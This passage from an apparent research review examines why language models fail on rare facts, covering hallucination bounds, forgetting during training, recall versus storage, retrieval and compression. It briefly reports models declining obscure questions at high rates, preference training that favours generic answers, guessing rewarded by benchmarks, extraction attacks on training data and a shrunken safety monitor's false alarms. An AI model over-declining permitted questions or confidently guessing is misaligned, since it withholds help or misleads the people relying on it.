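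The same goes for birthdays. If 20% of the mentions in the training data are singletons, about 20% of future mentions will concern people whose birthdays weren't in the data. The model has nothing to go on for these people. But pretraining has taught it to imitate text in which writers usually give a date, so it gives one too, and is almost always wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

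error ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of singletons, W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities are, on average, from the real frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, the floor for a perfectly calibrated model is about 18%.

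Kalai and colleagues also show that a learner can get close to this floor. The learner they construct memorises every answer in its training data, so it errs only on questions whose answers it never saw. Their result is therefore compatible with Feldman's, and the figures are consistent too. In Feldman's Zipf case, 17% of examples are singletons, so about 17% of new cases come from unseen subpopulations. With ten possible labels, a guess is wrong nine times in ten, which gives an error of about 15%, the figure Feldman reports for the best possible learner. A learner that does not memorise its singletons has an error rate 7 points higher.

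The theorem therefore predicts that a base model will make things up when asked about an accident that never reached the web, not that it will have lost the one web notice about the pump. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to be wrong about arbitrary facts that appear more than once, such as the details of published books and articles. Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, so those errors need another explanation, which could be limited capacity or forgetting.

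Further training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", and the bound doesn't apply to a model that does this. Kalai and colleagues think developers have little incentive to train for this thoroughly, because the benchmarks they compete on mostly reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

Unseen facts also include those that nobody has discovered yet. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, while varying the share of singletons in the training data. Models trained on more singletons found more of the correct answers in test sets newer than the models' knowledge. But by their account, a model will also produce one false proposal for every discovery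 if half of the plausible candidates are true. Anyone using a model to suggest hazards that no report has yet described should therefore expect false alarms, at a rate that depends on the field.

### Learning and forgetting during training

Feldman's learner never forgets, but a language model's weights keep changing after it has seen a fact. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to individual facts. They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, and added invented passages, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. The models saw some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, as either identical copies or paraphrases. After every step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the key phrase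 in sentences about the passage.

Each exposure raised the probability immediately, but it began to fall as training moved on to other text. Gains from repeated exposures added up because each exposure came before the model had lost all of the gain from the previous one. Forgetting slowed over time, with the model losing about the same fraction of its gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

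Identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the gain faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups were at a similar level. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that models learn more facts with longer training mainly because they see more facts and see them more often.

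If forgetting continues along the same curve, the gain from an exposure eventually falls to zero. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", a maximum interval between exposures beyond which a model never learns the fact, however long it trains. Suppose the gain takes 100 billion tokens to disappear. Gains from a fact that appears every 50 billion tokens would accumulate, but if a fact appeared only five times, evenly spaced, in 15 trillion tokens, the model would lose each gain before the next exposure. Bunching the five exposures together would help only temporarily, unless they came near the end of training. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 text sequences per step to 128, their estimate of the threshold fell by a factor of dozens.

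This is a plausible mechanism for losing rare facts. But Chang and colleagues found the threshold by extending a fitted line well beyond the steps they had observed, and they caution that it will vary from fact to fact. Their models were also small by current standards, and judging by the results of Huang and colleagues, the threshold is probably longer in larger models. When a fact appears in training should also matter. Models forgot the repeated passages more slowly late in training, when developers reduce the size of each update, and a fact that appears near the end is followed by less text that could make the model forget it.

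### Evidence that a few exposures can be enough

Some rare strings do survive training. By 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown that language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, including people's phone numbers and addresses. Some of these strings came from a single document, although one document can repeat a string many times. This work prompted the theory of Brown and colleagues. Feldman and colleagues quote an estimate, based on a later attack on the 2023 version of ChatGPT, that at least 0.852% of its training data could be extracted.

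A stranger's phone number is arbitrary and helps predict almost nothing else. If the training objective reliably dropped rare and useless details, phone numbers would be among the first to go. Still, extraction results show only that a model can keep a rare string, not how many equally rare strings it lost, because researchers find only the strings the model kept.

In 2025, researchers also found that a nearly constant number of documents can teach a model a particular behaviour, whatever the size of the corpus. A small number of documents can therefore be enough even when they are a tiny share of the data. Gu and colleagues showed with small models that this isn't always true, but those models had hundreds of thousands of biographies to learn, and a single behaviour presumably takes up far less capacity.

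### Filters that act before training

Developers choose the training data before training begins, and their filters can reduce the number of times the model sees a fact or remove the fact entirely.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Suppose 40 websites copied the notice about the pump word for word, and three journalists wrote about the accident in their own words. A filter that removes exact copies reduces 43 exposures to four. Chang and colleagues found that gains from identical copies fade faster than gains from paraphrases, so the model's learning falls by less than the number of exposures does. Removing copies of everything else also shortens the gaps between the remaining exposures. But a warning that people passed on only by copying it, as they do with official safety notices, is left with a single exposure.

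Quality filters can remove the notice altogether. The Decoder's *MIT's perplexity-based data pruning helps big language models learn faster* describes a method in which a small model measures how surprising each piece of training data is, and developers use the scores to choose what a larger model will train on. *When Less is More* (2023) tests several such rankings, including one based on memorisation, which gives a model the first 32 tokens of a document and counts how many of the next 32 the model reproduces exactly.

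A terse incident report full of part numbers is likely to score as surprising, and so is garbled text. A filter may therefore discard both or keep both, depending on whether it removes or favours surprising documents. The score can't reliably tell a rare but valuable document from noise, which is Feldman's problem at an earlier stage. Feldman's learner gets around it by keeping everything, but a filter can't do that because it has to discard some documents.

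### Giving up some facts to keep others

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model ends up with fewer correct facts than would fit. If a model has room for 600 facts and trains on 1,000, it will get fewer than 600 right, because it uses some of its capacity on facts it never learns well enough to answer correctly. The shortfall is larger when some facts appear much more often than others.

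That last effect may come more from the training process than from a limit on storage. Basareh and colleagues trained their models for much longer and found that capacity grew similarly with model size whether the frequencies were skewed or even.

Ye and colleagues propose training on fewer facts and evening out how often the remaining ones appear. They choose what to remove using only the training loss. On partly synthetic data, this let the model learn as many facts as its capacity allowed. A 110-million-parameter model trained this way from scratch on Wikipedia learned 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset.

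Once a model has learned a fact, the next hundred mentions do little, so the method loses little by cutting them, and this leaves more of the training for rarer facts. But the method also sacrifices facts that the model isn't managing to learn. The lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More* describes these as taking up space "without being learnable", and says that the method skips them while giving more emphasis to "rarer but learnable" ones. The method therefore helps moderately rare facts, probably at the expense of the rarest and most arbitrary ones.

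If the model shows some sign of learning the notice about the pump, the method could give it more weight than ordinary training would. If the loss stays high because the notice appeared only once and contains a model number that can't be guessed, the method would probably drop it, however serious the accident. The headline result is a total, so a model can answer 30% more questions and still be unable to answer the one a particular reviewer will ask.

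Pruning has one advantage over letting the training process determine which facts are lost. The developer can keep a list of the removed documents and put them in a searchable archive for the model to use. No such list exists for facts that were in the training data but that the model did not retain.

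## When a model fails on a rare fact, is the fact missing or hard to recall?

When one of the strongest current models gets an obscure Wikipedia fact wrong, it has usually stored the fact but cannot recall it. Nobody has shown the same for a fact that appeared once, in a report few people read. The hospital reviewer, whose model named no earlier accident with a silent pump alarm, therefore can't tell whether to keep questioning the model or start a search.

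### Counting the documents behind an answer

The best-known early evidence on rare facts does not show whether a model lacks a fact or has trouble recalling it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with the number of training documents from which the models might have learned each one. They used software to label the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question, they then counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The counts are rough because many of these documents don't state the fact. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore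 mean that only three or four documents state the fact.

Accuracy still rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who were given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

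Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the knowledge by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model already did badly on them. The experiment is good evidence that documents produce knowledge. For rare facts, however, it can't show whether a handful of documents left no trace in the model or left one too weak to affect the answer.

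BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times BLOOM's size, to match either people or a strong system built for the task. Their introduction gives a smaller example, 10¹⁵. The human standard was demanding because those people could read the article.

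### How the forecast has fared

No developer has built a model near that size. Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, so the forecast calls for a model about 360,000 times larger. Yet models have become much better at obscure questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, without using search, up from 54.5% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

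This isn't a direct test, because SimpleQA Verified doesn't sort its questions by document count. But the forecast assumed that only size would change, and developers have also changed the training data, the training methods and how long a model works before answering. The forecast appears to greatly overestimate the size a model needs to answer obscure questions well. Its other implication, that models gain rare facts slowly when only their size increases, has held up better and matches what Li found in open models.

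Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and rarity into a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the resulting 8,913 references against publication databases, and each reference received a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The main analysis covered 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The best fit was

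score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of publications on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 0.81 on climate change and 0.35 on rural school dropout. A topic with a tenth as many publications needs a model about twice as large to get the same score.

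The formula explains 60% of the variance in scores, with size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency for 18. Much of the rest presumably comes from training, since models of the same size differed by up to 0.23. The largest model of known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that closing this gap through size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the rounded coefficients above give a figure closer to 33 trillion.

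Part of the gap may have little to do with how often a model saw each paper. A model can fill a list on climate change with the ten most famous of a million papers, but it has far fewer to choose from on rural dropout, and perhaps none is famous. Smith also co-founded the checking service. The other four authors validated it against human reviewers, who found that it had never marked a fabricated reference as real.

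Smith and colleagues attribute their curve to interference between features that a model stores in overlapping form. Common facts give stronger signals than rare ones, so they stand out more from this interference, which is lower in larger models. If they are right, a model can store a rare fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. But their data can't confirm this, because they scored only the model's answers. Kandpal and Li also scored only answers, though Li used different questions.

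### Stored facts that models fail to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish facts a model is missing from facts it has trouble recalling. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band.

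To test whether a model had *encoded* this fact, they gave it the Wikipedia paragraph up to the words "along with bassist" and let it continue. In a variant, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. To test whether the model *knew* the fact, they removed the paragraph and asked for the bassist's name. They also asked the reverse question, which band Paterson had formed, and worded each question two ways.

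Each model answered every question eight times. If c answers were correct and i were incorrect, the model's grade on question q was

g(q) = c/(c + i)

A model counts as encoding a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the paragraph. It counts as knowing the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions that omit the paragraph. Calderon and colleagues measured knowledge both with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. They measured encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not pass by reasoning its way to the answer.

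A model might still guess the missing words from the paragraph. Calderon and colleagues filtered out facts that looked guessable, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain many of the correct answers on the rest. Li points out, for example, that a founding year between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, or 9 bits.

The table shows results for six of the 13 models tested, as percentages of the facts. Each row adds up to slightly less than 100 because the table leaves out the few facts that a model had not encoded but still got right with thinking.

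| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but, when answering without thinking, failed to recall 26–34% of them (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). The small Gemma models fail mostly because they never stored the facts, as expected from the earlier arguments about capacity. As the Gemma models get larger, this kind of failure becomes less common, and failure to recall accounts for a growing share of the remaining failures.

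Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tests, but as known only if it succeeds on four out of four. Only about 65% of the facts GPT-5 encoded met the full standard for knowledge, but it answered both wordings of the direct question correctly for 82.9% of them. Someone who asks about a fact in the same direction as the source text would therefore see about half as many failures as the 65% figure implies.

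A safety notice usually names a device and then describes the fault, but a reviewer who knows the fault and needs to identify the device may have to ask in reverse, which is harder. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise the connection but often failed to produce it. If the reviewer has a list of candidates, asking "was it one of these four pumps?" may work better than asking which pump it was.

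### Popular and rare pages

Calderon and colleagues compared encoding and recall for facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. When it answered without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21.3 points.

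Gemini 3 Pro's difficulty with these rare facts is mostly a problem of recall. The model encodes and directly recalls about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, and still recalled the same share of those it encoded, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. It had encoded about six in seven of the rare facts it failed on.

The same figures are less reassuring as failure rates. The model had not encoded 0.5% of facts from popular pages and 5.5% of facts from rare ones, an elevenfold rise. The share of encoded facts that it failed to recall rose only 2.4-fold. Missing facts are still a small part of the total on Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, but their rate rises faster than that of recall failures. If that continued for rarer material, missing facts would eventually account for most failures.

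Thinking helps most where recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare pages and 11.3 for popular ones. Among the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded.

This pattern suggests that thinking brings out stored facts, since most of these questions require little reasoning. With thinking, these models also answered the same question correctly more consistently across the eight attempts. Calderon and colleagues could therefore rule out that the models hit the right answer more often simply because their answers were more varied. The Gemma models, which had no such training, became less consistent when instructed to reason step by step, so longer answers alone are evidently not enough to produce this gain.

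### Training a model to recall what it has stored

An experiment with a different method supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions without thinking first. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in the training questions, so a model could not improve just by learning the answers during training.

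Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from 21.4% to 34.1%, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter version before this training. Much of the larger model's advantage apparently came from recalling facts that the smaller model had also stored in its weights.

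Before the training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions whose most probable answer was wrong, training corrected about half of those where the right answer had appeared 9–16 times in the samples, and 6–13% of those where it had never appeared. A fact can therefore be in the weights even when the model fails to produce it in 128 attempts, so it is very hard to show by asking that a model lacks a fact.

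These models showed no such improvement on the original version of SimpleQA, where they started at about 4–5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of correct answers to reward during training. That may not fully explain it, because they also exclude SimpleQA from their finding that training on one set of questions helps with another. If a model had stored the SimpleQA answers, learning to recall better from training on Natural Questions should have improved its score on SimpleQA too. Models of this size probably never learned many of those answers.

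### From Wikipedia to an obscure report

Models are unusually likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia, because developers often include it several times in training data and other websites copy it. Few people may read the page on Love and Money, but a model may have seen its opening paragraph many times. Calderon and colleagues call page views an imperfect measure of how often a fact occurs, and they limit their conclusions to Wikipedia. They also chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could test small models as well. The 95–98% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much of the web a model has stored.

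Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, started with web pages that a standard quality filter would discard and searched for pairs that disagreed about the same fact. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. The researchers turned these disagreements into 1,094 questions and asked 32 models to answer them from memory.

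The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. It failed on 2.4%, either by giving neither account or by adding a wrong one. This is limited evidence that models know what is in the pages that filters remove, because Pan, Lu and colleagues kept a question only if they could confirm both answers in independent, authoritative public sources, such as Wikipedia. The facts had therefore appeared elsewhere, often in more prominent places than the discarded pages.

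The results are more useful as evidence about minority reports. Pan, Lu and colleagues counted how many documents in a public collection of web text supported each side. When more documents supported the common side, models failed outright less often but gave more one-sided answers. They gave more complete answers when more documents supported the rarer side. Thinking raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points, which means the model had stored some of the accounts it left out when it answered without thinking. In a few cases, thinking made an answer worse because the model treated one account as the consensus and dropped the other.

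Leaving out the rarer account is not always a mistake. A model that gives only 26 August as Mother Teresa's date of birth may well be right. But the reviewer's one notice could look like the same kind of outlier, a single page saying that an alarm is silent when every manual says that it sounds. Results also varied by subject, with the models giving complete answers, on average, to 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events and 6.2% of those about consumer products and services. A hospital pump is closer to the second group.

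None of this covers a hazard that appears only once in the training data. A model might have forgotten the description during later training, as happened in Chang and colleagues' experiments, or retained it, as models did with the phone numbers that researchers have extracted. Researchers could help settle this by applying Calderon's completion test to models with public training data. They could find incident reports that appear exactly once in that data, give a model the first hundred words of each, and check whether its completion includes the fault.

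A pass would help the reviewer less than it seems. The test prompts the model with the original document, and a reviewer who had the first hundred words of the notice would probably have the rest too. The reviewer needs the model to recall the notice when asked about a *different* incident. Being "encoded" in Calderon's sense falls far short of that, although thinking helps somewhat.

### What can hide a stored fact

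A model can answer a question about a rare fact with a similar but more common one. For example, thousands of pages might state that a pump's alarm sounds when the battery is low, while one page states that the P-40 model's alarm stays silent. A question about the P-40 shares almost all its words with the common case, and only the model number points to the exception. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the rate of such errors rises linearly with the logarithm of how many times more frequent the common fact is. Increasing the common fact's frequency from 10 to 100 times that of the rare one therefore raises the error rate by as much as increasing it from 100 to 1,000 times.

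This is especially likely to affect warnings, because a warning is often an exception to a general rule. The error rate also rose with model size, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models recall more rare facts. Both could be true if larger models store more exceptions but also apply the general rule more strongly, though the balance may differ from one fact to another.

When models fail to recall a rare fact, they tend to give a more common answer instead. In the study by Smith and colleagues, Qwen3 8B's list of references included an author called Smith for all 24 topics. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40–70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any wrong guess will be more popular than a very obscure right answer. The paper's stronger evidence is that 20–40% of the wrong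 answers named something that appears alongside the question's subject more often than the right answer does.

The method of choosing words can also hide a fact. Some systems always take the most probable token. Others use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 90%, and discards the rest. Badhe and colleagues blame nucleus sampling, among other methods, for cutting off rare answers.

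Suppose a model completing "when the P-40's battery is low, the alarm" gives "sounds" a probability of 70%, "beeps" 15%, "flashes" 8% and "stops" 5%. The first three add up to 93%, so nucleus sampling at 90% discards "stops", and the reviewer will never see it as the next word however often they ask. Without the cut-off, it would appear about once in 20 attempts.

But the cut-off explains few of the wrong answers that people get. Even without it, somebody who asks once in this example would have only a 5% chance of seeing "stops". Asking 100 times would almost certainly produce it, but the person wouldn't know to believe it. When Yang and colleagues took the most frequent of 32 answers, accuracy barely improved. The problem is that the model ranks the right answer too low, and their training worked by moving it up.

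Badhe and colleagues describe how training on human preferences can also lead a model to favour generic answers, or to decline obscure questions to avoid the penalty for a mistake. Models differ widely in how often they decline. On the research group Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time when given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch AI now adds an instruction that discourages models from declining.

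A low score on such a test may therefore reflect questions the model declined to answer as well as facts it has not stored. For the reviewer, "I don't know" is far better than "there is no such case", because it gives them a reason to look elsewhere. An overseer who wants to know what a model has stored should prompt it to guess, then treat each guess as a lead to check.

### How far retrieval closes the gap

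Retrieval means looking up documents and giving them to the model, so that it doesn't have to rely on its weights. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied a paragraph containing the answer, even weak models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. They then used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives unusual words more weight. Three paragraphs chosen this way improved accuracy at every level of rarity, and most of all on questions about rare facts.

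More recent figures come from FACTS, a set of Google benchmarks that tests models separately on memory and web search. The table below uses the results from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

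The two columns come from different questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact benefit of search. But the models are 46 points apart on the memory questions and only 11 points apart on the search questions, so search evidently makes up for many of the facts a model doesn't store, can't recall or won't offer. According to Google DeepMind, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro the error rate fell by 55% on the search questions and 35% on the memory questions. Gemini 3 Pro still got about one search question in six wrong.

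Search systems can also struggle with rare facts. Many use dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers and the system looks for documents whose numbers are close to those of the question. This can match "the alarm stays silent" with "no audible alert", which share no words. But *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that dense retrievers do much worse than BM25 on simple questions about named things, and that they generalise mainly to names that were common in their training. *RPDR* (2026) describes how a retriever may match only the familiar part of a rare name, such as "John". Similarly, a dense retriever could return notices about the wrong model of pump, while BM25 would find the model number but miss a notice that described the fault in other words. Using both covers some of the weaknesses of each.

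A larger limitation is that a reviewer who has never heard of the fault won't think to search. Software can make that decision instead, and Badhe and colleagues describe systems that search only when they detect that a question concerns something rare. But a model that confidently applies the common rule to the P-40 may give no sign that a search is needed.

A hospital could instead search its archive automatically for every incoming report, so nobody would have to suspect a precedent before looking for one. The system would still have to choose what to search for, and in a two-page account of a delayed treatment, "delayed treatment" is a more obvious choice than a sentence about a battery. A model that retained some information about the earlier death might pick out the battery, so what a model has stored still matters even when the documents can be searched.

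## Do pruning and quantisation remove rare knowledge first?

Pruning and quantisation usually remove facts with uncommon answers before those with common answers, but the tendency is moderate. Researchers disagree about whether facts on obscure *subjects* are also lost first, and one large study found the reverse. This matters to the hospital reviewer because the model they use may be a compressed copy of the one its developer trained.

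### Three ways to shrink a model

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, or removes whole neurons or layers. Methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT run sample text through the model and remove the weights that seem to affect its internal activations least.

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 leaves it only 16 possible values and shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to about 35. Some methods also round the activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs.

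Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token, whereas ordinary training uses only the token that came next.

Developers have combined pruning, quantisation and distillation in a safety monitor. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta shrank a model that checks chatbot conversations for dangerous content so that it could run on a phone. Meta removed four of the model's 16 layers, narrowed the rest, rounded the weights to 4 bits and distilled from an 8-billion-parameter monitor. The result takes up 0.44 gigabytes, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary 1-billion-parameter version. Its F1 score in English, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.904, compared with 0.899 for the ordinary version and 0.939 for the 8-billion-parameter monitor. But in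 French it wrongly flagged 7.2% of safe messages, up from 1.2% for the ordinary version. Fedorov and colleagues recommend the largest monitor where developers can run it, and warn that some categories, such as defamation and elections, may require factual knowledge.

This is a single monitor from 2024, and its main constraint was a phone's memory. An organisation with 10,000 incident reports to read has an obvious reason to choose a cheap model, but there is little public evidence about which models such organisations choose.

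### Early evidence from image classifiers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of an image classifier at each of several levels of pruning and tested them on ImageNet. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but on 170 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. Quantising the model so that all the arithmetic used 8-bit whole numbers affected fewer classes, 119.

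Hooker and colleagues also picked out the images that pruned models usually labelled differently from unpruned ones, and asked 85 people to describe a sample. About 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. The researchers concluded that pruning harms the long tail, but their evidence is stronger for *difficult* images than for rare ones. In 20% of the affected images, the official label was wrong or the picture didn't show enough to justify it, and even unpruned models got only 40% of them right.

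### Seven kinds of damage

Later studies of language models seemed to contradict each other. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) found that pruning only 30–35% of the weights harmed answers to factual questions. In *UniComp* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B pruned with Wanda kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning. The knowledge tests were multiple choice, so a model could score by guessing or by recognising an answer it could no longer produce.

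Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, tried to separate these influences. They took eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and damaged each in up to seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were real compression methods: Wanda, SparseGPT and the quantisation method GPTQ. The models then attempted 16 tasks, including arithmetic, capital cities, school science and looking up a code in the prompt. Each task came in four formats: choosing the answer from a list, writing it, putting it in a short piece of computer code, or writing it twice. Before each main test, Wang and Bagci registered their prediction and the result that would count as a pass.

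They found that a simple formula described most of the decline:

c ≈ exp(−n · h)

Here c is the share of a model's original above-chance accuracy on a task that remains after damage, h is the strength of the damage, and n is the task's fragility. If one task is twice as fragile as another, damage that leaves the sturdier task with 50% of its above-chance accuracy leaves the more fragile one with 25%. Tasks failed in much the same order whatever the type of damage. Within a model, the median correlation between these orders was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage and 0.875 for real compression compared with random damage.

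Much of this order depends on the margin by which the undamaged model prefers the right answer to its closest rival. Suppose damage shifts this margin by a random amount. The answer survives unless the shift is larger than the margin, so survival depends only on the ratio of the two. For that to fit the formula above, fragility must be proportional to the margin raised to some negative power. Wang and Bagci estimated the power at about −2 in an analysis they had not preregistered. Halving the margin would then quadruple the fragility, so if damage left one task with 80% of its accuracy, a task with half the margin would keep 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

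### Which facts survive

Wang and Bagci tested whether damage removes rare facts first, using only questions that the undamaged model had answered correctly. They calculated how often all the damaged versions of the model still gave each correct answer, and counted how often that answer appears in Dolma, a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of training text. For capitals, they counted how often the country and the city appear together.

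More frequent answers survived better in all eight models. The median rank correlation between an answer's frequency and its survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions, where 1 would mean that frequency predicted the order of survival perfectly and 0 that it didn't help. The correlation was 0.08 for codes that the model only had to find in the prompt. So frequency matters mostly when the model has to recall the answer from its weights. This is reassuring for a reviewer who puts the whole report in the prompt, though a compressed model may still read less well than the original.

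Frequency only moderately predicted which facts Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ would remove (correlations of 0.23–0.37). On average, models kept about 17 percentage points less of their ability on the rarest quarter of answers than on the most common quarter, while the gap between the easiest and hardest answer formats was 42 points. Survival under random damage predicted removal considerably better (0.58–0.71), so something other than frequency also makes a fact fragile. Before shrinking a model, a developer could therefore add noise to its weights and check which known hazards it stops naming.

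The damaged models' wrong answers tended to be common ones. When a model gave the wrong capital, that capital was more common than the right one in 62–100% of cases, depending on the model. As in *Popular but Wrong*, this is partly inevitable when the right answer is rare. The multiple-choice results are better evidence. When models chose wrongly, they picked the most common of the three wrong options 48–62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

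The facts in this experiment were also much more common than the web notice about the pump. Bulgaria and Sofia, for example, appear together about 541,000 times in Dolma. For science questions, the count includes every appearance of the answer's words, so it measures how common the term is rather than how often the fact appears. Extending the result to facts that appear only once is a guess, though a natural one.

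The shared order applies only to short answers, because longer tasks such as writing code and reasoning step by step failed the registered test. Within a model, GPTQ damaged tasks in roughly the same order as random damage did, but the order under GPTQ barely correlated between models (a median correlation of 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for the two pruning methods). Wang and Bagci also did not test whether compressed models recognise rare, dangerous events.

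### More evidence on quantisation

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) provide stronger evidence about quantisation in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They rounded the activations of four small models to 4 bits and asked each model 2,000 trivia and search-engine questions. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy fell by 10–23%.

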